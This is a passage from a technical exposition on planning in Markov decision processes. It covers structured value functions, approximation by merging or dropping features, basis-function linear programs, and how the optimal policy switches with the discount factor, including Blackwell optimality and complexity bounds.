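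Doubling weights are the extreme case. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 11 different totals, and four equal weights give only five. With equal weights, a diagram needs 10 tests and five leaves, because it only tracks how many features are true. A tree still needs 16 leaves, because it can't merge paths that have reached the same count.

A reward with only two values can lead to an exponential number of state values. Guestrin and colleagues use a problem with n switches in which the agent earns a reward only when all of them are on. The agent can turn on a switch only if all the earlier ones are on, and doing so turns the earlier ones off. The best policy therefore goes through every state in binary order. Each state is a different number of steps from the reward, so discounting gives each a different value. With four switches and γ = 0.9, a state 15 steps away has 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of the final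 state's value.

With 12 switches there are 4,096 states, and the furthest is 4,095 steps from the reward. Even at γ = 0.99, discounting over that distance shrinks the reward to about 10⁻¹⁸ of its size. Hoey and colleagues tested a close variant of this problem and had to set the reward at 10¹⁶ to stop the values of distant states from vanishing. On problems like this, where no two states have equal value, the planner with trees ran about 100 times slower than standard modified policy iteration. With 12 features, the planner with diagrams was about 20 times slower than the standard method, and the gap narrowed as the problems grew.

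Most problems fall between these extremes, but the number of groups tends to grow as the planner looks further ahead. Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues (2000), in *Optimal and Approximate Stochastic Planning using Decision Diagrams*, describe the influence of features as "bleeding" through the model over time. In the ring of computers from the previous section, a machine's chance of working at the next step depends on its own state and that of the machine before it. Two steps ahead, it depends on three machines, and eventually on the whole ring. Many of the resulting groups differ only slightly in value, though, which suggests merging those that are almost equal.

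### Merging similar values

In 1996, Boutilier and Dearden proposed giving each leaf of the value tree a lower and an upper bound, and replacing a subtree with a single leaf when the subtree's values are close together. In one problem with ten features and no exact structure, a small amount of this *pruning* made planning 50 times faster, with an average error of 0.5%.

*APRICODD* (St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier) applied the idea to diagrams, where the planner can merge any two leaves, wherever they are in the diagram. One example has eight leaves, with values 1.1, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6, 9.3, 9.7 and 9.8. Merging values within 0.5 of each other reduces these to three leaves: 1.1, 5.1 to 5.6, and 9.3 to 9.8. The planner uses the middle of each range as its estimate, so no estimate is off by more than 0.25.

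A small error in the values can still change what the robot does, because the planner chooses actions by comparing their values. In the coffee-and-mail problem, a robot with nothing in hand can reach a state worth 27.80 by getting coffee or one worth 26.73 by picking up mail. If the planner merges values within 1.1 of each other, those two states can share a leaf. The two actions then tie, and the robot may pick up the mail first. If it acts well from then on, its return is 24.06 instead of 25.02, a loss of about 4%.

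St-Aubin and colleagues measured the trade-off on a manufacturing problem with 28 yes-or-no features. They set the tolerance for merging as a percentage of each round's range of possible values.

| Tolerance | Time (seconds) | Leaves | Error in the policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 271 | 527 | 0 |
| 1% | 562 | 117 | 0.13% |
| 3% | 113 | 58 | 5.45% |
| 4% | 69 | 48 | 1.20% |
| 5% | 38 | 38 | 2.48% |
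| 10% | 6 | 15 | 11.33% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 6 | 16.66% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 1 | 31.25% |

A tolerance of 1% made planning slower, because merging takes time and the diagram remained large. Between 3% and 5%, planning was two to seven times faster and the policies were still fairly good. The loss didn't grow steadily with the tolerance, since the policy at 3% was worse than the ones at 4% and 5%. Its error also exceeded the tolerance, which is possible because the tolerance limits only the error in the estimated values, and a policy based on those estimates can do worse. With tolerances above 40%, the policies were close to always taking the same action. At 50%, all states share one leaf, so the planner assigns them all the same value.

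### Leaving out minor features

A cruder approximation drops whole features before planning starts. Suppose the penalty for an open coffee request is 30 points instead of 3, while the penalties for mail and mess stay the same. To save time, a planner might ignore the other penalties and start with only the coffee request. It then adds every feature that affects the chance of meeting the request, namely the robot's location and whether it has coffee, and then any feature that affects those. Boutilier and colleagues note that this process stops at three features, so the problem shrinks from 400 states to 20.

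The resulting robot never tidies. Tidying has no effect in the reduced model, so the planner can delete the action. The robot will leave a filthy lab as it is even when it has nothing else to do, although the designer's reward still gives a point per step for each degree of tidiness. It won't deliver mail either. An exact plan would include both jobs whenever they didn't delay the coffee. Doubling the penalty for mess would change the robot's behavior only if it led the planner to keep tidiness in the model.

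Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, derive a limit on the error. States that differ only in the dropped features form one group, and the planner gives each group the midpoint of its range of rewards. If no group's rewards span more than δ, the midpoint is wrong by at most δ/2 on each step. Summing over all future steps with discounting, the estimated value of the plan is wrong by at most

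δ / (2(1 − γ)).

The same limit applies to the difference between the estimate and the best achievable value, so the plan can fall short of the best one by at most twice that, δ/(1 − γ). In the office, mail and tidiness together account for up to 6 points per step. At γ = 0.9, the estimate can therefore be off by up to 30 points and the plan can fall short by up to 60. At γ = 0.99, these limits rise to 300 and 600.

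Dearden and Boutilier tested the method on a robot that fetches coffee from a shop across the street. The robot earns 0.8 per step while the user has coffee and 0.2 while the robot is dry, with γ = 0.95. Crossing the street in the rain without an umbrella usually gets the robot wet. Keeping only the features relevant to coffee cut the problem from 64 states to 8 and the planning time to 2% of the original. The reduced plan agreed with the best one in nearly every state. The exception was on rainy days when an umbrella was available in the office. The robot left without it because the features needed to handle that case had been dropped.

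Luck also helped. Once the user has coffee, all actions are equally good in the reduced model, and the planner happened to choose "deliver coffee", which does no harm. If it had chosen "move", the robot would have kept crossing the street in the rain for no reason.

The method also picks its features before determining what the agent can control. It might keep a heavily weighted feature that the robot can't influence, such as the building's temperature, and drop a lighter one that it could easily improve. Dearden and Boutilier therefore treat the reduced plan as a possible first draft. It can serve as the starting policy for policy iteration on the full problem, or guide a search that looks a few steps ahead in the full model.

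### Adding up functions of a few features

Trees have trouble with sums, so another approach is to make the value function itself a sum. Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed this for factored MDPs in 1999, and Guestrin and colleagues developed it into practical planners. The designer chooses a set of *basis functions* h₁, …, hₖ, each of which depends on only a few features. The planner then looks for weights that make

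V(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + wₖhₖ(x)

a good approximation of the true values. As the previous section showed, the best values are generally not an exact sum even when the rewards are. A sum can, however, take far more different values than a tree of the same size. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, four functions produce 16 values, whereas a tree with four leaves can hold only four.

One way to find the weights begins with an exact method that treats planning as a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The variables are the values of the states:

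minimise Σ V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

The solution is V*. If a set of values meets every constraint, a Bellman update can only lower them or leave them unchanged, and repeated updates lead to V*. The original values are therefore at least as high as V* in every state. Since V* also meets the constraints, it is the lowest set of values that does.

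Suppose a robot's only task is to deliver mail, and it earns 1 point per step after the delivery. Let A be the value with the letter at the mailbox, B the value with the letter in hand and C the value after delivery. The constraints that matter are C ≥ 1 + 0.9C, B ≥ 0.9C and A ≥ 0.9B. The lowest values that satisfy them are C = 10, B = 9 and A = 8.1, as before.

Now suppose the designer provides only two basis functions, a constant and one that is 1 when the mail has been delivered. Neither depends on whether the robot is holding the letter, so A and B must be equal. The lowest values that meet the constraints are then A = B = 9 and C = 10. Picking up the letter doesn't increase the estimated value, so a robot at the mailbox may wait there forever and earn nothing, even though the model is correct and includes the reward for delivery. Adding a third function, equal to 1 when the robot has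 the letter, solves the problem by making the values exact.

### Solving the linear program without listing states

Basis functions reduce the number of variables to one per weight, but each state-action pair still has its own constraint. A ring of 40 computers, in which the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing, has 41 × 2⁴⁰ constraints, or about 45 trillion. Guestrin and colleagues get around this problem in two steps.

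The first uses the fact that if a function depends on only a few features, its expected value one step ahead also depends on only a few. The expected value of "machine 5 works" on the next step, for example, depends on machines 4 and 5 and on the action. For each action, every constraint therefore requires a sum of small functions to be no greater than some limit. If the largest possible sum is within the limit, all the constraints for that action hold.

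The second step finds the largest sum by eliminating one feature at a time. Suppose the sum is

f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₁, x₃) + f₃(x₂, x₄) + f₄(x₃, x₄).

Only the last two terms involve x₄. For each combination of x₂ and x₃, the planner finds the best choice of x₄ and stores the result as a new function of x₂ and x₃. It then eliminates the remaining variables in the same way, starting with x₃, until a single number is left. With yes-or-no features, trying all 16 combinations takes 63 additions and comparisons, while elimination takes 31. (The paper gives 23, which seems to leave out eight comparisons.) The saving grows quickly with the number of features. In the ring of 40 computers, each elimination step involves at most three machines, and therefore at most eight combinations.

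The weights are unknown when the planner sets up the linear program, so it can't compute these maxima as numbers. Instead, it adds a variable for each entry of each stored function and requires that variable to be at least as large as every option it replaces. The resulting linear program is much smaller and has the same solutions for the weights. The method becomes impractical if the features are so interdependent that eliminating one always creates a function of many others.

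Guestrin and colleagues report experiments on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. They could check the results against the true optimum only for networks of up to ten machines, where the policies were closer to optimal than the estimated values were. In these tests they found the weights with a form of policy iteration that uses the same elimination trick. For a central server with up to six clients, the values were off by 12%, but the policy was as good as the best one. For a ring of eight machines, the values were off by about 10% and the policy was 6% worse than the best one. The linear program was faster than policy iteration, so it had time to use more basis functions, and with those it found better policies.

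They also compared the linear program with the APRICODD planner. On a problem designed to suit trees and diagrams, both found the same policy and APRICODD was faster. On the problem with the switches, the diagrams grew exponentially, while the linear program found the best policy using one function per switch and a constant. In a more realistic network, where machines run jobs and a reboot kills the job in progress, the two were about equal up to four or five machines. Beyond that, APRICODD took much longer and its policies got worse, because it had to lump too many different states together.

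Some problems need both sums and tests. If a user doesn't care about mail until the coffee arrives, the reward has two rules: subtract 3 while the coffee request is open, and subtract 2 if the request has been met but mail is undelivered. Guestrin and colleagues extended their method to rules like these. Each rule applies only under certain conditions, and the planner adds up those that apply. In a network where every machine could affect a central one, but only one did so at a time, the version with full tables took exponentially longer as the network grew. The version with rules avoided this exponential growth, but managing the rules made it slower than the table version on simpler networks.

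The main weakness of the approach is that someone has to choose the basis functions, whereas a planner that uses trees or diagrams groups states automatically. Guestrin and colleagues recommend starting with functions that can express the reward, then adding one for each feature and one for each pair of features that directly affect each other. The planner can then check how much one more Bellman update would change the values. If no value would change by more than ε, the policy based on those values falls short of the best one by at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

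In the mail example with two basis functions, an update would lower the value at the mailbox from 9 to 8.1 and leave the other values unchanged, so ε = 0.9 and the loss is at most 16.2. The actual loss for a robot that waits forever is 8.1. The check also identifies the state with the largest error, here the one where the letter is still at the mailbox, so the designer knows where the basis functions need another feature.

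## Where the best plan switches as the discount factor changes

All the planners described so far take γ as given. Changing γ changes the values immediately, but the best plan often stays the same until γ passes a threshold where another plan becomes best. In a small problem, the designer can find these thresholds by writing each plan's return as a formula in γ and checking where the formulas cross.

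### Coffee first or mail first

Take the endless coffee-and-mail problem again, with 3 points per step for coffee, 1 for mail, and a 0.3 chance that each coffee delivery succeeds. A job that pays w points per step and is finished after k steps is worth wγᵏ/(1 − γ). Let N be the number of delivery attempts the coffee needs, and let G be the expected value of γᴺ. An attempt takes one step, and with probability 0.7 the robot is back where it started, so

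G = γ(0.3 + 0.7G), which gives G = 0.3γ/(1 − 0.7γ).

Suppose the robot starts with nothing in hand. If it does the coffee first, it finishes the coffee after 1 + N steps and the mail two steps later. If it does the mail first, it finishes the mail after 2 steps and the coffee after 3 + N. The two plans are worth:

- coffee first: (3γG + γ³G)/(1 − γ)
- mail first: (γ² + 3γ³G)/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the second line from the first and substituting for G, a factor of 1 − γ cancels and leaves a lead for coffee first of

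γ²(6γ − 1)/(10 − 7γ).

The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so coffee first is better exactly when γ exceeds 1/6. At γ = 0.9 it is better by 0.96 points, the difference between the 25.02 and 24.06 found earlier. Other orders, such as fetching both items before delivering either, are worse at every γ above 0.

When γ is very small, only the earliest possible reward matters, which comes after two steps under either plan. The robot therefore goes for the mail, as it did with two steps left before a deadline. After three steps, the coffee has had two chances to arrive and is worth 3 × 0.51 = 1.53, so even a modest weight on later steps makes coffee the better plan.

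With both items already in hand, there is no switching point, because delivering the mail first beats delivering the coffee first by γ/(10 − 7γ) at every γ above 0. After both attempts, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same in either order, so the plans differ only in the reward on the step between the attempts. That reward averages 1.0 × 1 = 1 if the mail went first and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 if the coffee did. Discounting shrinks both numbers by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger.

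That argument fails when the robot still has to fetch things, because a fetch gives no immediate reward and leads to reward only through later steps. The discount factor γ determines how much those later rewards count.

### Paying now for a reward that lasts

Tidying involves a cost now and a benefit later. Suppose the robot is in an untidy lab and tidying costs 3 points. A tidy lab pays 1 point per step and becomes untidy with probability 0.1 on each step. By the formula for a condition that may be lost, one round of tidying is worth γ/(1 − 0.9γ). It beats waiting when

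γ/(1 − 0.9γ) > 3, or 3.7γ > 3, or γ > 3/3.7 ≈ 0.811.

The robot can also tidy again whenever the lab gets untidy. This makes tidying more valuable but leaves the switching point where it is, because at that point another round of tidying is worth exactly what it costs. With repeated tidying, an untidy lab has the value

(3.7γ − 3)/((1 − γ)(1 + 0.1γ)),

which is 3.03 at γ = 0.9, compared with 1.74 for tidying once. Below 0.811 it is negative, and the robot does better to wait for ever and earn 0.

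Raising γ doesn't always make a job worthwhile. If the lab became untidy with probability 0.5 per step, one round of tidying would be worth less than 2 points at any γ, so the robot would never tidy if doing so deducted 3 points. More generally, if tidying deducts c points and the lab becomes untidy with probability p per step, the best plan switches at some γ below 1 only if cp is less than 1.

### One reward soon or a larger one later

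The plan can also switch between two discount factors that look almost the same. Suppose the robot can have 1 unit after 1 step or 3 units after 11 steps, but not both. The two are equal when γ = 3γ¹¹, so the switch is at

γ = (1/3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.896.

At γ = 0.89, the early reward is worth 0.890 and the late one 0.833. At γ = 0.90, they are worth 0.900 and 0.941. Rounding 0.89 up to 0.9 therefore changes the best plan. Near the switch, the two plans have similar discounted values, but the late reward is three times as large before discounting.

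For a late reward k times as large that comes n steps later, the switch is at (1/k)^(1/n):

| Late reward is larger by a factor of | 10 extra steps | 100 extra steps | 1,000 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.960 | 0.9960 | 0.9996 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.9891 | 0.9989 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.9772 | 0.9977 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.9550 | 0.9954 |

Most of the table lies above 0.9, so in a problem with long delays much can change between 0.9 and 1.

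### Why the number of switches is finite

A larger problem may have many switching points, but never infinitely many if its states and actions are finite in number. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the standard proof, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in 1962:

1. The Bellman equations for a fixed policy can be written as V = R + γPV, where P is the table of transition probabilities under that policy. Solving them by Cramer's rule gives each value as one polynomial in γ divided by another. The formula for repeated tidying is an example.
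2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is then also a ratio of polynomials. Such a ratio either is zero at every γ or is zero at only finitely many.
3. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, so there are finitely many values of γ at which any two policies cross. Between two neighbouring crossings no pair changes order, so the set of optimal policies stays the same.

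The range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own set of optimal policies. At a switching point, the policies from both neighboring intervals are optimal. The best achievable value doesn't jump there, but its slope may change.

There can be any number of intervals, even with only two policies. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's construction, one action pays 1 point immediately and nothing afterwards. The other leads through a row of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, for a return of r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. The right choice of rewards makes this polynomial pass through 1 at any chosen set of discount factors, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the best action changes at each of them. A plan that is best at a low γ can therefore become best again at a much higher one.

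The proof depends on having finitely many policies to compare. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) explains why it fails for an agent that cares about risk as well as the average return. The agent's objective is (1/θ) ln E[e^(θ × return)], where θ sets how strongly it seeks or avoids risk. The best discounted policy may then use a different rule at every step, so there are infinitely many candidates. A weaker result still holds. For any given step, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the best discounted policy uses at that step gives the best long-run risk-sensitive average when the agent follows it for ever.

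### Estimating values at another discount factor

A designer who has solved a problem at one γ may want to know how the values would change at another. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derive limits that don't require solving the problem again. Let ‖V‖ be the largest value in any state, ignoring signs. For discount factors α and β, with β the larger,

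‖V_β − V_α‖ ≤ (β − α)/(1 − β) × ‖V_α‖.

In the coffee-and-mail problem, the largest value at γ = 0.9 is 40, so raising γ to 0.91 can change any value by at most (0.01/0.09) × 40 ≈ 4.4 points. The value with both jobs done rises by the full limit, from 40 to 44.4. The value with nothing in hand rises from 25.0 to 29.1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 gives a limit of 360 points, which is again exact when both jobs are done but of little use for estimating the other values.

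To choose between actions, a planner needs only the differences between values. Feinberg and He also limit how much these can change:

largest change in any difference ≤ κ(β − α)/(1 − κβ) × (highest value − lowest value at α).

Here κ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the next state depends on the present one. For any two states and an action in each, the overlap is the total probability that the two distributions over next states share, and κ is 1 minus the smallest overlap. If κ is 0.5, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the difference in value between two actions by at most 9% of the spread in values, so switches are likely only where two actions were already close. The limit is looser in the office, where κ is 1 because two robots that stay put in different rooms can't be in the same state on the next step.

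Feinberg and He's results also show that the best plan never switches in some problems. If all states have the same optimal value at any one γ, their optimal values are equal at every γ. The best immediate reward is then the same in every state, and taking it is optimal at every γ.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Above the last switching point, the set of optimal policies stays the same as γ approaches 1. A *Blackwell-optimal policy* is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Every finite MDP has at least one such policy, because the range of γ splits into finitely many intervals and any policy that is optimal throughout the last interval is Blackwell-optimal.

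Another way to judge a policy over the long run is its *average reward*, also called its gain:

g = lim (1/T) × (expected total reward over the first T steps), as T grows.

A robot that tidies whenever the lab is untidy spends one step tidying, loses 3 points, and then has a tidy lab for ten steps on average. It earns a net 7 points per 11 steps, or 0.64 per step, while a robot that waits earns 0.

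For γ close to 1, a policy's value is approximately

g/(1 − γ) + h,

where h is the *bias*, the total by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its average over time. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so a policy with a higher average reward eventually wins. Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the best average reward. Among policies that tie on the average, the one with the higher bias wins, and any further ties depend on smaller terms that the approximation leaves out.

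A policy can have the best average reward without being Blackwell-optimal. In the coffee-and-mail problem, both orders average 4 points per step because both jobs eventually get done. A robot that waits a year before starting also averages 4. The two orders differ in bias, which is −19.3 for coffee first and −21 for mail first when the robot starts with nothing in hand. Coffee first is Blackwell-optimal, and its lead approaches 1.67 points as the discount factor approaches 1.

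A policy can also be optimal at a high γ without being Blackwell-optimal, most simply because the best policy may switch again at a higher γ. If the choice is between 1 unit of reward after 1 step and 3 units after 1,001 steps, taking the early reward is optimal at γ = 0.99 and 0.998, but not at 0.999.

There is a subtler reason too, as Grand-Clément and Petrik show with an agent that has three actions to choose from at the start and no choices afterwards. The three actions have these returns:

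- action A: 1
- action B: 6γ − 8γ²
- action C: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

Action B beats A between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. A is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards, so it is Blackwell-optimal. Action C's return peaks at exactly 1 when γ = 3/4, where it ties with A, and C is worse than A at every other γ. A planner that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 may therefore return C.

Because of such ties, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest threshold above which the discount-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It is 3/4 in their example, 1/6 for coffee and mail, 0.811 for tidying, and 0.896 for the choice between 1 and 3 units. If you know this threshold or any upper bound on it, you can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem with a γ above that value.

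Older methods can find such a policy directly. One, from the 1960s, divides the whole range of discount factors into intervals on which the best policy stays the same. Another solves a nested series of equations. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation of either, whereas software for discounted problems is common.

### How close to 1 the last switch can be

Their upper bound comes from the polynomials in the proof. When two policies cross, the γ at which they do so is a root of a polynomial, and γ = 1 is a root of the same polynomial. A result from number theory gives a minimum distance between different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so the crossing can't be arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose there are n states, all probabilities and rewards are multiples of 1/m, and no reward is larger than r/m in size. Then the Blackwell discount factor is below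 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2N^(N/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n × r × m²ⁿ × 4ⁿ.

The tidying problem has two states, tidy and untidy, with m = 10 and r = 30. The formula gives η ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴. The best plan actually switches at a discount factor of 0.811, so the bound is correct but not useful in practice.

In October 2026, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, greatly improved it. As in policy iteration, a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state improves it. It is therefore enough to compare policies that differ in one state, and these comparisons lead to much simpler polynomials. Allamigeon and colleagues state the result for the interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). If all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and all probabilities are multiples of 1/M, the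 last switch satisfies

ρ ≥ 1 / (4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × B),

where B is the number of ways to choose ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ items from n + 1. For the tidying problem, with W = 3, M = 10 and B = 3, this gives ρ ≥ 1/360. Any γ above 0.9972 is then sure to be high enough, and a computer can handle that easily.

The bound still approaches 1 rapidly as states are added. For the 400-state office, even if every probability were a multiple of 0.1, the bound would be within about 10⁻⁵²⁰ of 1. Value iteration would take far too long to finish at such a γ. Linear programming can handle it in principle, because its work grows with the number of digits in γ rather than with 1/(1 − γ). The problem therefore counts as solvable in polynomial time.

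No proof can improve the bound much in general, because in some problems the best plan switches at a discount factor that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem whose last switch has ρ at most 1/((2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹), which shrinks with M at the same rate as the bound.

In a version with four states and M = 10, a robot can decline a shortcut for ever and earn nothing, or take it for 1 point each time. After each shortcut, a safeguard fails with probability 0.1. If it fails, a second safeguard fails with probability 0.1 on the next step, and if that fails too, a third fails with the same probability on the step after. If all three fail, the robot loses 1 point per step for ever. Otherwise it returns to the start and can take the shortcut again.

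A robot that keeps taking the shortcut will eventually ruin things, after 1,110 steps on average, so its long-run average reward is −1, compared with 0 for declining the shortcut. But at γ = 0.99 the shortcut policy is worth 74.9 points, because the permanent loss usually comes too late to matter much. Declining becomes optimal only when γ exceeds about 0.9990. Each additional safeguard that fails with probability 0.1 moves this threshold roughly ten times closer to 1, so with six such safeguards a robot would take the shortcut even at γ = 0.99999.

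Without chance events the worst cases are milder, but the distance between 1 and the last γ at which the best plan switches can still shrink faster than any inverse power of the number of states. The guarantee is considerably better if the designer wants only the best average reward. For a 400-state problem without chance events and with rewards between −9 and 9, any γ within about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ of 1 is high enough to achieve that.

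These bounds are all for the worst case, but the coffee-and-mail problem settles on its final plan at γ = 1/6. A γ above the bounds is certainly above the last switch, but a γ below them may be too. Solving the problem at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would reveal many of the switches that matter in practice, although the shortcut example with six safeguards would keep the same plan at all three values and switch at a higher γ.

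### Small rewards that distract from large ones

The dispute over discounting is partly about what to conclude when the plan does switch. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a row of states with a small reward at one end. The agent starts there and can stay for ε points per step, or walk H steps to the other end and earn 1 point per step for ever. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so staying is better exactly when

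ε > γᴴ.

At γ = 0.9 and a distance of H = 44 steps, γᴴ is 0.0097, so the agent prefers 0.01 points per step at its current position to 1 point per step at the far end. Denis finds it hard to see why anyone would want this, apart from laziness. He calls a discount factor *myopic* if it is too low for a Blackwell-optimal policy to be optimal at that discount factor and all higher ones, so 0.9 can be as myopic as 0.

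The best plan switches at γ = ε^(1/H), the same formula as for a single late reward. For ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, this is 0.9954, so walking is the best plan for less than 0.5% of the range of discount factors between 0 and 1. Denis notes that researchers mostly set γ around 0.9 without giving reasons. Someone who tries a few values without knowing the distance may miss the range that works.

Choosing a γ just above the switch may not be enough either, because most algorithms find only approximately optimal policies. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the switch is at γ = 0.955. At γ = 0.956, walking is worth 0.253 and staying 0.227. An algorithm that guarantees a policy within 0.03 of the best could return either one, though walking has an average reward of 1 and staying 0.01. A higher γ widens the gap in value, and at γ = 0.99 walking is worth 36.6 and staying 1.

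Whether the agent that stays has made a mistake depends on where its γ came from. If the robot really does break down with probability 0.1 on each step, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving a 44-step walk, and staying is the right choice. Denis's objection applies when nobody has such a reason and 0.9 is only a habit or a convenience for the algorithm, which is the more common case. (Some researchers also plan with a γ below the true one on purpose.)

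### Discounted or average reward for an endless job

Average reward gives the answer Denis wants without anyone having to choose γ. Boutilier and colleagues cite several papers from 1993 to 1995 that recommended it for ongoing tasks like the robot's, although most AI planning work used discounting. Naik and colleagues recommend it because it ranks policies even when no policy is best in every state.

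Its weakness is that it ignores everything that happens in a finite time, such as the year the idle robot above keeps the user waiting. Denis adds that the order of the rewards doesn't affect the average. This is true when only finitely many rewards are reordered, but not for every reordering of an endless stream. For example, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … averages ½, but the same rewards taken in the order 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … average ⅔.

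Average reward is also harder to work with. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a tiny change in a policy can change its average drastically. In the shortcut example, a robot that never takes the shortcut averages 0. A robot that takes it once in a million opportunities still eventually causes the permanent loss, so it averages −1. A learning algorithm that improves a policy by small adjustments can't detect such a jump in advance. The Bellman update for average reward also isn't a contraction, so the proof that value iteration converges no longer applies, and many methods for average reward need extra assumptions about the problem.

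Blackwell optimality resolves the complaint about finite delays because it selects for the best average reward and then breaks ties by bias, so it would never select the robot that waits a year. It also handles Meinert and colleagues' example of a robot that wrecks the lab once and then works perfectly, because the damage lowers that robot's bias and a robot that avoids it ranks higher. Naik and colleagues' practical objections to a γ near 1 still apply to an agent that has to learn.

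Blackwell optimality involves a strong judgement about time, even for a planner with a perfect model. A permanent gain of 0.001 points per step is worth 0.001/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1,000 once γ is above 0.999999. A Blackwell-optimal robot would therefore accept a one-off harm of 1,000 points, or even a billion, for that gain. At γ = 0.99 the same gain is worth only 0.1 points, so a robot using that discount factor would refuse. Few users would want either extreme applied to every decision, which is another argument for the explicit constraints that Meinert and colleagues recommend.

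## Using a lower discount factor than the task calls for

A planner can use a different discount factor from the one that defines good behaviour. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate the two in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The *evaluation discount factor*, γₑ, is part of the task and determines how much a plan is worth. The *planning discount factor*, γₚ, is a setting of the planning algorithm. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe this kind of γ as a parameter rather than a preference.

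With an exact model and unlimited computing time, setting γₚ below γₑ could never improve the plan, because planning with γₑ would already find the plan that scores highest at γₑ. Designers lower γₚ partly to save computation and partly because most models contain errors.

### Running time

Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes at most

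k = ln(starting error / target error) / ln(1/γ)

rounds, rounded up. For γ near 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ, so the number of rounds grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ). In the full office, rewards lie between −9 and 0, and a planner that starts with a value of 0 everywhere is off by at most 9/(1 − γ).

| γ | Rounds to cut the error a hundredfold | Rounds to get every office value within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
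| 0.9 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1,136 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 13,704 |

The last column grows faster because the values get larger as γ rises. These guarantees are for the values, and the plan often stops changing much earlier, as it did for coffee and mail.

For policy iteration, the best guarantees also depend on γ. Scherrer, in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, proves that with n states and m actions per state, Howard's method stops after at most

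n(m − 1) × ⌈(1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(1 − γ))⌉

rounds. The proof counts discarded actions. The policy's largest shortfall from the best values shrinks by at least the factor γ per round. Once it has shrunk enough, the worst action in the starting policy can't come back. At most n(m − 1) actions can drop out this way. For the office, with 400 states and eight actions, the limit is 67,200 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 19 million at 0.999. Real problems usually need a handful, but both numbers are tiny next to the 8⁴⁰⁰ possible policies.

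*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, September 2026) showed that when γ isn't fixed, Howard's policy iteration can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states, even if actions have no chance effects and each state has only two actions. Earlier examples of exponential growth relied on chance events. Zhong and Ye's states work like the digits of a binary counter, and policy iteration steps through every number the counter can show. By their formulas, a 20-digit counter needs 2,369 states and takes policy iteration through about a million policies.

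The discount factor in that example is within 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰ of 1, so the result doesn't contradict Scherrer's guarantee for a fixed γ. The result matters more to anyone using policy iteration at the extreme discount factors that guarantee Blackwell optimality. For problems without chance events, Dantzig's rule is a safer choice because its running time is polynomial for any γ. It changes only the action with the largest improvement in each round.

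### Errors that build up with distance

Suppose a tidy lab becomes untidy with probability 0.15 per step, but the robot's model uses 0.1. One step ahead, the model's estimate of the chance that the lab is still tidy is 6% too high (0.90 against 0.85). Ten steps ahead, it is 77% too high (0.35 against 0.20). A lower γₚ gives these distant, unreliable predictions less weight.

A model can also be more accurate in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore proposes a separate planning horizon for each state, based on the largest error the model accumulates around that state. The agent learns to estimate these errors from experience.

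Jiang and colleagues explain that a short horizon helps because it protects against overfitting, or fitting a plan to accidents in the data. They fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, only one policy qualifies at γ = 0. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. With n states and m actions, the set includes at least mⁿ⁻² of the mⁿ policies when γ is close enough to 1, as long as the top reward isn't available in every state. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024 policies.

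Raising the discount factor never removes a policy from the set. A policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 under some model is also optimal at γ = 0.99 under a slower version of that model, in which the state stays the same on 91% of steps and changes as before on the rest. Every policy's value in the slower model at γ = 0.99 is ten times its value in the original model at γ = 0.9, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

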